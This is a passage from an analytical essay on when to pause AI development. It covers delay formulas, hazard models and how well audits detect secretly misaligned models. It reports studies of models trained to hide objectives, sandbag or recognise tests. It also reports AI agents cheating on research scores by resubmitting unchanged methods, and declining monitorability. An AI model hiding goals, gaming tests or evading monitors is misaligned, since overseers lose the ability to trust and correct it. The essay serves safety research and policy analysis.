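If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

If the launch risk is 50 percent and research cuts it by 1 percent a year, the first year of research removes half a percentage point of risk. But 2.5 percent of people die that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses about 1.25 points and the formula gives no delay. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the first year removes five points, well above the loss from waiting. Each later year removes less because less risk remains, and the people who die waiting would have had a better chance of surviving a launch. The gain and the loss are equal after about 9.4 years, when the risk is down to 19 percent. If research halves the risk every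 year, they are equal after about 3.9 years, at a risk of 3.4 percent.

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch once the risk is | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% | Best delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
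| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In the 50 percent column, the longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress. At a starting risk of 95 percent, however, the slowest progress gives the longest delay, because almost nobody would survive an immediate launch and people who die waiting give up very little.

With a 50 percent launch risk, launching at once gives the average person 700 expected years of life. Waiting 9.4 years while research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year raises this to about 910. A one-year pause adds about 52 years if research cuts the risk by 10 percent and 325 if it halves the risk, but loses about 9 years if research cuts the risk by only 1 percent. If alignment is easy, the same pause loses about 34 years.

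These delays are sensitive to assumptions that have nothing to do with AI. Replacing the death rate of 2.5 percent with the actual worldwide rate of about 0.75 percent lengthens the 9.4-year delay to about 20 years, although this overcorrects because people would age while they waited. Discounting future years at 3 percent changes the best delay with the slowest research from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. The formula is too sensitive to use for setting a date, but it does show how much the case for a long pause depends on research making steady progress.

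Hidden difficulty can also make the formula's result wrong, because the developer has to enter the launch risk it believes in. A developer whose models pass every test might enter 5 percent, and with research that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best delay under the formula would be zero. If the true risk were 50 percent, people would lose the 210 years of life expectancy that the best delay would have added. Hidden difficulty probably lowers r as well, since researchers who cannot see a fault have trouble telling which repairs work.

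The formula also leaves out people's own wishes, which was part of Haggstrom's objection to Bostrom's work. Under the model, Haggstrom, who is 58, should be in more of a hurry for AI than most people. Yet he finds the case for speed abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Counting the danger month by month

Bostrom's formula places all the risk at a single launch, while in Gan's model it builds up as a company runs its AI systems and trains stronger ones. Gan's model covers the 18 months of full-speed development after the Automated Coder, during which computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

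The hazard in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) · speed] · e^(−S).

F is the capability of the strongest model, h is the state hazard of running that model, and k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. The step hazard for a month is k times the rate at which capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves both hazards, for the current model and every later one. Early research is valuable here because lessons from a weak model are assumed to keep reducing the hazards of stronger ones.

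Each month at the usual level of spending, S grows by 0.086, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Moving all computing power to safety research multiplies the safety budget by 20 but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months.

A month's pause lowers risk if the knowledge gained, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of running the current model for another month. At the start of the period, almost all the hazard lies ahead (1.386) and the current model is fairly safe (0.002 a month). If the company moves its capability computing to safety research during the pause, it gains 0.186 in knowledge a month, so the first month reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.255 (0.186 × 1.386 − 0.002).

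Twelve such months add 2.23 to the stock of knowledge, which cuts all later hazard to about 11 percent of what it would have been. The pause itself adds a hazard of only 0.011. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.160, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. This assumes that the company then follows its original schedule a year late and does not try to catch up.

The same pause helps less if it starts later. Gan's formula gives a 31 percent chance of catastrophe if the pause starts in month 12, 50 percent if it starts in month 15, and 81 percent if it starts in month 17. By month 17, there is little danger left for new knowledge to reduce, and the company would spend a year running a model that is already very dangerous. Taking the model offline during the pause would avoid much of this risk, so a late pause needs a wider scope than an early one.

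If the first month of a pause lowers risk in this model, so does every further month. Gan's company would therefore pause for as long as its lead over rivals allowed. Bostrom's formula sets an end to the pause because it counts the people who die waiting, whom Gan leaves out. A government would have to consider both its lead over rivals and these deaths.

### How far to trust the 15 percent

Gan calibrated the estimates in his preprint to the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. He treats the group's regime of safety cases as a 12-month pause with ordinary safety spending and calculates how productive research would have to be to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He then uses that productivity to estimate the effect of a pause with far more safety spending. The 15 percent is therefore an extrapolation from two illustrative numbers. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and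 check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of its output.

The pause removes about 88 percent of the cumulative hazard whatever the starting risk, so a 25 percent risk would fall to about 3 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 0.6 percent. Even in the second case, the risk would fall by more than four percentage points, which is more than the earlier estimates of the harm from a one-year delay (0.3 to 2.4 points).

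Research productivity matters much more. With all computing power devoted to safety research, the fitted time to halve the hazard is 2.9 months, but no measurement rules out three years. If it took three years, the same 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 69 percent.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the danger

A regulator who does not know how productive safety research is can control the delay or the danger, but cannot be sure of both. Under a fixed pause, development resumes on a set date, at a higher risk if the research turns out to be unproductive. A hazard ceiling, such as the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month for each company, requires companies to slow down until they meet it, so unproductive research means a longer delay.

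Gan sets his ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, which uses up exactly a year of lead at the fitted productivity. At half that productivity, the ceiling uses up 25 months of lead, and at a quarter, 52 months. The table compares the ceiling with a 12-month safety pause at the start. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in every row, and the figures for the pause follow from Gan's formula.

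| Research productivity | Delay from the pause | Catastrophe with the pause | Delay from the ceiling | Catastrophe with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 12 months | 15% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 38% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 56% | 52 months | 95% |

The ceiling does badly here partly because it limits the hazard in each month but not the total. A company that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would run a 77 percent risk. The ceiling also has no effect until the hazard reaches the limit in month 13, so it doesn't slow the company in the early months, when research protects the most. When research is weak, the company spends years just under the limit and accumulates more risk than it would at full speed.

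Some of this depends on how Gan sets up the comparison. If research is less productive but the models are unchanged, going at full speed also becomes more dangerous. Halving research productivity then raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent. The ceiling lowers that to 88 percent and uses 33 months of lead.

A company could also meet the ceiling more sensibly by doing its safety research first. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the research needs at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, counting the 18 that development takes anyway and the 12 that its lead allows. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months are too few, and the company cannot meet both the ceiling and the deadline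 under any rule.

Gan assumes that outside assessors can measure the hazard. If the difficulty is hidden, they would estimate a low hazard, and a ceiling would limit only the hazard they estimate. A fixed pause would go ahead regardless of their estimate, which gives it an advantage. If assessors can see the difficulty, the ceiling has the advantage of not expiring before research has succeeded.

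### What customers lose

Safety research during a pause uses computing power that could have served customers, and the pause delays improvements to the service. Gan estimates both losses for a policy in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development schedule. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow that schedule, rather than half.

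In the strictest version, the company spends a full year on safety research and afterwards also puts all its spare computing power into safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The company loses only 13 percent of the value of five years of service, because most of that value comes in the later years, when the models are better and computing power is more plentiful. The risk of catastrophe falls to 2 percent at the fitted research productivity, or to 8 percent if research is 69 percent as productive as that.

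At the fitted productivity, the version that meets the ceiling with the smallest loss of service value has 7.5 months of safety research. The company then divides its computing power into 21 percent for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. This version loses 4.1 percent of five-year service value and leaves an 8 percent risk, but customers lose about half the value of the service over the first two years.

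These percentages are probably too low for a real company, since Gan's computing power keeps growing however little customers receive. Customers and investors pay for a real company's growth, and one that served nobody for 30 months would struggle to buy more chips. The loss also rises if development is slower, reaching 43 percent of five-year service value under the strictest version if full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18. On the other hand, the comparison includes the full value of services on the full-speed path, even though that path has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

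### Pausing early or late

In 2023, opponents of a pause argued that pausing early would deprive alignment researchers of strong models. Researchers would have to test their ideas on systems no more powerful than GPT-4, which the opponents thought developers could already align fairly well. Progress depends on trying a method on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, and the opponents considered much of the theory from that time useless or misleading. They also thought alignment and capability research were nearly inseparable, so halting one would slow the other.

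The history is some evidence, but researchers would be much better placed in a pause now than they were before 2020, because they could study models far stronger than GPT-4 and use them as research assistants. This weakens the argument from history less if the difficulty is hidden, because a fault that appears only in later models may leave nothing to find in current ones.

Bostrom gives the most developed case for pausing late. He divides safety research into the periods before and after AI of the critical capability exists. In the first period, researchers work on weaker systems and have to guess which methods will carry over. In the second, they can run the critical system in a restricted environment, look for its faults and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress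 for about another year, and then several slower years, after which only fundamental research would remain.

An example with invented rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent when the system first exists, and research then cuts it at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months and 50 percent a year for the next twelve. After those fifteen months, the risk is 14 percent. If progress then slows to 10 percent a year, launching is the best choice under Bostrom's basic formula, because the risk is below the 19 percent threshold. Fifteen months of research at 10 percent a year before the system existed would have lowered the risk only from 50 to 44 percent.

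Hurrying can even make sense if a windfall is coming. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the critical capability would arrive in five years by default, and the best plan launches it after only 1.3 years. Hurrying would be a poor choice if the difficulty is hidden and the windfall never comes, for instance because the system behaves well whenever researchers study it.

Gan tests whether late safety research is more useful than early research if stronger AI models make it more productive. He compares 12-month safety pauses that start at different times, with and without two changes to his model. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months. In the other, half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end.

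| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Catastrophe at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps much only in the last row, where stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also fades. Higher productivity alone isn't enough, because later research protects only the rest of the path. Fading knowledge alone changes the best time to start but lowers the risk by just 0.03 percentage points, or by about one percentage point if the development period is 36 months.

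Even in the last row, the best start is fairly early, at month 9.2, when the model has covered less than a fifth of the range of capability and about 94 percent of the danger still lies ahead. Starting too late is much worse than starting too early. A pause that starts nine months too early leaves 30 percent risk instead of 27, while one that starts about six months too late, in month 15, leaves about 42.

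Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they assume different kinds of pause. In Bostrom's model, researchers can study the finished system without exposing the world to it. In Gan's, the paused company keeps running its latest model, which is itself dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in supports Gan's assumption, because it began during internal testing. But Gan tests only a gradual tripling of productivity, so a sudden jump at the end could still change his result.

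People who opposed a pause in 2023 disagree with Gan less than it first appears. He starts counting at the Automated Coder, so even his earliest pause gives researchers models that can do all of a company's software engineering, and it comes much later than a pause at GPT-4 would have. His results are not evidence for or against a pause years before that point, when research might be much less productive and its lessons might lose almost all their value.

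Hidden difficulty makes both conditions for waiting more plausible. Researchers learn little from models that show no fault, and methods that fix the visible faults of today's models may not work on later ones. But hidden difficulty also makes a late pause harder to time, because a developer that misjudges how dangerous its models are can easily start too late. Together, these arguments favour pausing around the time when AI can automate AI research, while most of the danger is still ahead, rather than long before or at the last moment.

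### If research achieves nothing

If alignment is secretly hard and research does not reduce the risk, r is zero. Bostrom's model then reduces to the choice between launching now and never launching, with the same 97 percent limit on risk. If the risk is below that limit, a temporary pause only adds deaths, and if it is above, never launching is better under the model.

A fixed pause does little direct harm in Gan's model if it comes early. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 76 percent. In his full simulation, the probability falls slightly, but only because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company then moves through the dangerous stages faster.

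Slowing down late increases the risk more. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8. Both rules keep increasingly dangerous models running for longer while nobody learns how to make them safer.

In this world, a hazard ceiling becomes a moratorium because the company can never produce the knowledge it needs to proceed. That would be the right outcome, as long as assessors could see the danger. If they couldn't, only a halt that didn't depend on their judgment would help, and it would have to last until somebody found an entirely new approach to alignment.

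## Checking whether research during the pause would reveal the difficulty

Research during a pause can lower the risk, but the developer also has to find out whether the risk has fallen. Bostrom and Anthropic both treat these as separate benefits of safety work.

Research can make a model safer without revealing how hard alignment is, or the reverse. The security fixes that Anthropic made during its 2026 delay, for instance, provided no evidence about its models' goals. An audit that uncovers a hidden goal leaves the model as dangerous as before, although the developer now knows not to release it. Attempts to make a model safer can also hide the difficulty, because training it on the test that would have exposed a fault may make the test useless without fixing the fault.

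A pause that lowers risk can still save lives even if it doesn't reveal how large the risk is. In Gan's model, twelve months of research protects people whether or not anyone measures the result. But information about the difficulty of alignment is most valuable when developers can't otherwise tell whether alignment is easy or hard. A good enough test would reveal hidden difficulty, and developers could then respond. The same test would let a safe system go ahead years earlier if alignment is easy to achieve but hard to prove.

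### When a result counts as evidence

A test tells two worlds apart only if its pass rates differ between them, as in the earlier examples, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the developer's estimate that alignment is secretly hard, *h* the pass rate in that world and *e* the pass rate if alignment is easy. After a pass, the estimate becomes

*p* · *h* / [*p* · *h* + (1 − *p*) · *e*].

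Suppose the developer initially puts the probability that alignment is secretly hard at 30 percent and the probability that it is easy at 70 percent, and knows that systems pass 90 percent of the time when alignment is easy.

| Pass rate if secretly hard | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 77% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 80% | 28% | 46% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
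| 95% | 31% | 18% |

In the fourth row, the developer learns nothing from the test, however difficult or expensive it was. In the last row, a pass is slight evidence that the system is dangerous. This could happen if dangerous systems were careful to appear safe while safe ones occasionally made mistakes.

Research cannot be reassuring on average. In the first row, the developer has a 69 percent chance of seeing a pass and a 31 percent chance of seeing a failure, and the average of the two resulting estimates, weighted by those chances, is the original 30 percent. So a developer that is sure its pause research will be reassuring should either lower its estimate now or admit that the research could not produce a bad result.

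In practice, nobody knows *h*. Suppose dangerous systems pass either 20 percent of the time or, because the test cannot detect the fault, 90 percent of the time, and that both are equally likely. One pass lowers the estimated risk from 30 to 21 percent. Each further pass lowers it by less, and it never falls below about 18 percent, because a test that cannot detect the fault would also produce a long run of passes. To lower it further, the developer has to try the test on systems known to be dangerous and see whether it detects the fault.

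### Bostrom's model of periodic tests

Bostrom builds testing into his model of when to launch. When an AI system first reaches the critical capability, its launch risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The decision-maker considers all seven equally likely, so the average risk is 50 percent. Safety research then lowers the true risk on a known schedule, fast at first and slowly later.

Each time research has cut the risk by another 20 percent of its current level, the system takes a test. It fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 40 percent risk fails 40 percent of the time. The decision-maker updates the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule after each test and chooses whether to launch or wait about every 18 days. The solution is a policy that covers every possible sequence of test results, whereas the earlier models gave a single launch date.

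By the first test, research has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, the decision-maker's estimate falls to 24 percent, because the riskiest systems would probably have failed. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64 percent.

Testing raises expected utility, Bostrom's measure of how much good life people can expect, in all eight of his scenarios, but only by between 0.06 and 3.58 percent. He compares the policy that uses tests with the best fixed pause that someone with the same initial uncertainty could choose without test results. In the scenario with the largest gain, the average wait grows from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, the average wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises by 1.5 percentage points, because systems that keep passing no longer have to wait as long as the others.

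Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to how few tests there are and how little each one reveals. In the scenario with the largest gain, the tests come after about two months, seven months, 20 months and six years, and they are too coarse to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He adds that real tests could also show researchers which faults need work, a benefit the model omits, and that testing has no value unless decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

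The model's most important assumption is that riskier systems fail tests more often. In a secretly hard world, this is false. Suppose a system starts with a 99 percent risk and passes every test because the tests cannot detect its fault. After three passes, a decision-maker who trusts the model puts the risk at less than 9 percent, when the true risk is 51 percent. Without tests, the estimate would have been about 26 percent, so the tests made the estimate worse. If the decision-maker knew that the tests could not detect the fault, the results would change nothing and the best policy would again be a fixed pause.

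### What audits of altered models have found

Researchers can measure how often audits miss a dangerous system by making one on purpose. They train a concerning behaviour into a model, train the model not to reveal it, and ask auditors who haven't been told what the behaviour is to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether teams could discover a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers, and to conceal that this was its objective. Three of the four teams, all with access to the model's internals and training data, discovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not discover it. This is encouraging, but it suggests that an outside inspector who can only chat with a model would run a much weaker audit than its developer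 could.

The experiment was hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer cannot play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent investigating the same model succeeded 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data mattered most. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the scores may overstate the agents' ability.

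A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had described to it, and its tests distinguished altered models from unaltered ones in 88 percent of runs. A third agent searched for anything concerning and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person still had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. The second agent had an easier task because researchers had told it what to look for, which they could not do if the difficulty were hidden.

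*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a wider study, used 56 altered versions of one open model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or giving only good news to Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which had a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than this tool.

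Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the model. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against trusting tools that have been shown to work on only one kind of model, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

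The table uses these success rates to calculate roughly how much a clean audit should change the 30 percent starting estimate. It assumes that an audit would clear a safe model 90 percent of the time.

| Audit | Runs that missed the planted behaviour | Estimate of "secretly hard" after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, hidden-objective model | 87% | 29% |
| Many agents pooled, same model | 58% | 22% |
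| Conversation only, 56 models | 64.5% | 23% |
| Best tool, 56 models | 42% | 17% |
| Average tool, hardest group | 77.8% | 27% |

None of these audits would justify much confidence by itself. A developer could combine several, but agents that share a blind spot will miss the same fault.

The assumed 90 percent also needs testing. All 56 models had a fault to find, so the study measured how often audits miss faults but not how often they wrongly flag safe models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models, and the auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first and two of five after a second phase. Five models are too few to give a reliable rate, but a developer learns as little from auditors who cannot recognize safe models as from auditors who clear every model.

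Planted behaviours may also differ from the ones that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, targeted training leaves a compact trace inside a model, which could make the model easier to audit than one whose fault developed gradually. The researchers also chose faults that they could describe. A secretly hard world could contain faults that no one has thought to plant, and audit scores don't measure how often auditors would miss those.

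### Repairing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and shared their scores.

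For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five public tests at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, then checked the leading methods on a test the agents had never seen. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held in longer conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system plays out scenarios designed to provoke misconduct in another.

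Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost much less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

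In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 brought the early version's score on a Petri audit of the ten failures to 65 percent in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

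This makes research productivity look high, at least for faults that someone can measure, and it strengthens the case that a pause with good AI assistants could remove many of them in weeks. It is much weaker evidence about whether alignment is easy or secretly hard, because quick repairs should work on every failure that has a public test in either case. If alignment is secretly hard, the dangerous failures would be those without a test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new, or too minor in today's models, for anyone to have written an evaluation. In those cases the agents have no score to improve.

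The experiments also show that a test becomes less useful once developers optimise for it. When agents trained against only one public test, the improvement did not generalise. Using several tests and adding an unseen one helped, but all of them measured the same named failure. Petri is not a reliable way to find failures that haven't been named. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations from Petri's standard scenarios, its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. The agent got much better at detecting models that defer to mistaken users but much worse at detecting a hidden concern for animal welfare, partly because it followed Petri's leads and neglected its own.

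AI systems will probably do much of the research during any future pause. Bowkis (2026) argues in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that their work could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them intends to deceive. Much of alignment research has no clear measure of success and depends on human judgement, which has systematic flaws. Training pushes AI systems towards work that people approve of, so their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake, so ten studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one.

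Bowkis makes this case by argument, and the ten-failure experiments avoid the problem by using fixed tests to decide what works. Even so, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an AI system repeated the retesting problem by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But their monitor checked for cheating after the fact, and they did not test it against agents determined to evade it.

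### Models that recognise tests

A dangerous model is more likely to pass a test if it can tell the test from real use. Suppose, with invented rates, that safe models pass 90 percent of tests, while dangerous models pass 90 percent of the tests they recognise and 20 percent of the others. If dangerous models recognise one test in ten, their overall pass rate is 27 percent, and a pass lowers the developer's estimate that a model is dangerous from 30 to 11 percent. If they recognise six in ten, their pass rate is 62 percent, and a pass on the same test lowers the estimate only to 23 percent, less than half the earlier drop.

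By 2025, models had become fairly good at telling evaluations from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al.) tested this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al.) looked for signs of this recognition inside 15 open models and found that the signal grew steadily with model size. Both studies predate the models now at issue, so they are better evidence that the ability is growing than of how strong it is now.

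A perfectly aligned model might recognise a test because its story is implausible, and still behave just as it would anywhere else. We should expect models to recognise tests more often as they improve, whether alignment is easy or hard, so this increase alone should barely change our estimate of the probability that alignment is hard.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared Petri audits with real interactions and measured how often the audit seemed more realistic. For audits of reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success without doing the task, the rate was only 4.6 percent. It rose to 32.8 percent after the auditor was given instructions, tools and code from actual use.

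The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test should have behaved worse once the tests were harder to detect, so this kind of finding can help distinguish a world where alignment is easy from one where it is secretly hard. The result is mildly reassuring about one kind of misconduct in the models that Kissane and colleagues tested. However, the audits still lost about two in three realism comparisons, so a model that looked for signs of a test could often have found them.

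Monitoring models in real use avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on staged situations. But OpenAI has reported lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra than in its earlier models. This finding, too, is consistent with alignment being either easy or hard, since a more capable model may need to write out less of its reasoning, whatever its goals. Even so, the same period without an incident is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it would have been for its predecessors, and developers could reasonably spend part of a pause on reversing the decline.

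### A pause that waited for a study

The United States has tied a research pause to a commissioned study once before. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. The pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The government also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted about half of them.

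The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for recommendations. The NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to analyze risks and benefits to inform the board's work. In May 2016, the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and proposed criteria for identifying it. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing such projects before funding them.

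The study showed which experiments were riskier than others, but not how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. Gryphon compared the risk of altered viruses with that of natural strains, but found the data on human error in laboratories too poor for a reliable estimate of how often accidents would infect someone. After the study, scientists still disagreed about whether the knowledge gained was worth the danger. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written another policy.

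Officials ended the pause because they had set up a review process, not because anyone had shown the research to be safe. That may have been sensible, since the board had narrowed the problem to a few kinds of experiment. But an AI pause that ended the same way would leave open how hard alignment is. The closest parallel is the missing data on laboratory accidents. Anyone could have known in 2014 that the safety of the research depended on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, and three years would have been long enough to start collecting better figures. For AI, the equivalent figure is the rate at which dangerous systems pass safety tests.

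The study and recommendations took about 19 months, and turning them into policy took about 19 more. A one-year pause planned around a government study would probably end before the study was finished.

### Results that would tell the worlds apart

The most useful early project is to measure how accurate the alignment tests are. Auditors would examine a mixture of safe and altered models without knowing which were which. The developer would then learn how often each kind passes, which are the two pass rates in the formula. The altered models should come from several kinds of training, and some should have faults that arose from badly designed incentives instead of direct instruction. Existing tools would allow a first round within weeks, and a broad one would probably take several months. The developer would then know how much to trust later test results about whether alignment is easy or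 secretly hard, although this project would not settle that question.

Several other projects should give different results depending on how hard alignment is. Nobody has timed most of this work on frontier models, so the durations are rough guesses.

| Research | Expected result if alignment is easy | Expected result if it is secretly hard | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare behaviour in audits with matched real use | Little difference | Behaviour worsens as signs of a test disappear | Weeks |
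| Watch models do tasks that last for days | The same faults as in short tests | Faults that short tests never showed | Months |
| Create a fault through bad incentives, then apply normal safety training | The fault disappears everywhere | The fault disappears only where graders look | Months |
| Forecast the faults of the next model, then check | Most forecasts hold | The new model has serious faults that nobody forecast | Weeks for past models, half a year or more for a new one |
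| Explain how a model's goals produce its behaviour | The explanation correctly predicts good behaviour in new situations | The explanation exposes goals that tests missed | Years, if it is possible |

The first three projects study only existing models, and a fault may need abilities that none of these models have, as in the uptime monitor example. All three projects could therefore give the "easy" result even in a secretly hard world. Good results should still lower the developer's estimate of the chance that alignment is secretly hard, because some secretly hard worlds would have shown a difference, but they cannot lower it to zero.

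Long tasks are also slow to study. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. They expect that some failures will appear only during days of independent work, and that researchers will need many such runs to observe them reliably. Capability is usually easier to measure, so they worry that alignment will improve more slowly. This supports a pause, and a longer one than their fast results might suggest.

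The main problem is whether evidence from today's models applies to future ones, and forecasting comes closest to addressing it. Chen and colleagues propose training a system to predict the faults of each generation of models from what developers knew about the previous one. Researchers could first try this on past generations. If forecasts from GPT-4's time would have missed the main faults of the models that followed, clean test results today deserve little trust. If the forecasts would have caught nearly all of those faults, that is real evidence for an easy or openly hard world, although the next generation could still break the pattern. Researchers would have to keep later knowledge out of the forecasts, which is difficult when the forecaster is an AI system trained on recent text.

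An explanation of how a model's goals work would be the strongest evidence, since it could cover situations that nobody has tested, but it is also the evidence that research is least certain to produce. A developer could check a proposed explanation by using it to predict what a model will do after researchers change some of its internals. Many such predictions would have to be correct before the explanation could outweigh a suspicion that alignment is hard.

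A six-week delay is long enough for a first comparison of audits with real use, and perhaps for a small blind audit. A one-year pause is long enough for everything in the table except the full explanation, but if it stops all training, researchers can't check forecasts against a new model. Losing that check matters because forecasts are hardest to tailor to the results when the model does not yet exist. A pause could permit the check by allowing one modest increase in capability, in a sealed environment, after researchers had published their forecasts and said which results would extend the pause.

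## Allowing for rivals, unused compute and pauses that never end

The estimates so far are for a pause that every developer observes and that ends on time. In practice, a rival may continue development, unused compute may accumulate, or the pause may never end. How much harm these failures do depends on the pause's design and on whether alignment is easy or secretly hard.

### A lead is a fixed budget

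A country that stops alone can wait only until its closest rival catches up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains the difference with a model of two countries. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at first, but there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. The follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace, so its progress slows near the end and catching up takes 12 months. Gan chose the settings to reproduce the AI Futures Project's figures, so the 12 months are an input to the model rather than a finding.

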